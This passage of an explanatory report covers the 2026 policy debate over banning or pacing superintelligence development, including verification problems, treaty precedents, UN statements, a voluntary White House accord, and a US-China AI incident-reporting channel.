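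Verification is a problem for pacing as well as for a ban. Amodei's third step would require inspectors to verify that China was complying with a limit on speed, which is harder than verifying a ban on large training runs. Anyone who thinks a ban is unverifiable should therefore doubt the third step too. Amodei partly accepts this, since he proposes attempting global coordination "to the extent this is possible" and relies on chip controls to keep China behind in the meantime.

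Supporters of a ban also appeal to precedent. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written before the summer's incidents, the Labour peer Hunt pointed to the nuclear treaties of the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. Miotti observed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. These agreements show that rivals can restrain themselves, but several countries still built nuclear weapons after the big powers tried to stop the spread. The world survived each of those failures, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work without a single failure if the any-developer premise is true.

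Hunt also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Several company leaders have thus said they would hold back if everyone else did, and only governments can make that a binding rule.

### How governments responded

World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations in the third week of September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events. The UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common tests and better disclosure of incidents. None of this bound any company. Aguirre welcomed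 the calls but wanted each country to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement.

In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported, while signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court and sets no limit on the pace of development. Amodei regards it as a step towards embedded evaluators across the industry. Vice President J.D. Vance used more cautious language than Trump, according to Miotti, who quoted him as telling the companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

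Three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties urged the prime minister to adopt Sobel's bill, which ministers had declined to support. Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack also did more than anything else to build support in the US Congress. He expects that overcoming Trump's opposition would take another demonstration at least as shocking, and that the public would then rally to "ban superintelligence" because the phrase is easy to explain. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. By contrast, the standfirst of Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

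The most concrete step between governments came from the United States and China. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The American announcement called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the reporting channel, which resembles one of the early confidence-building steps in MIRI's summary of its agreement. The channel could limit the damage from another attack like July's if the country where the attack began noticed it in time, but the channel does not restrict what either country may train.
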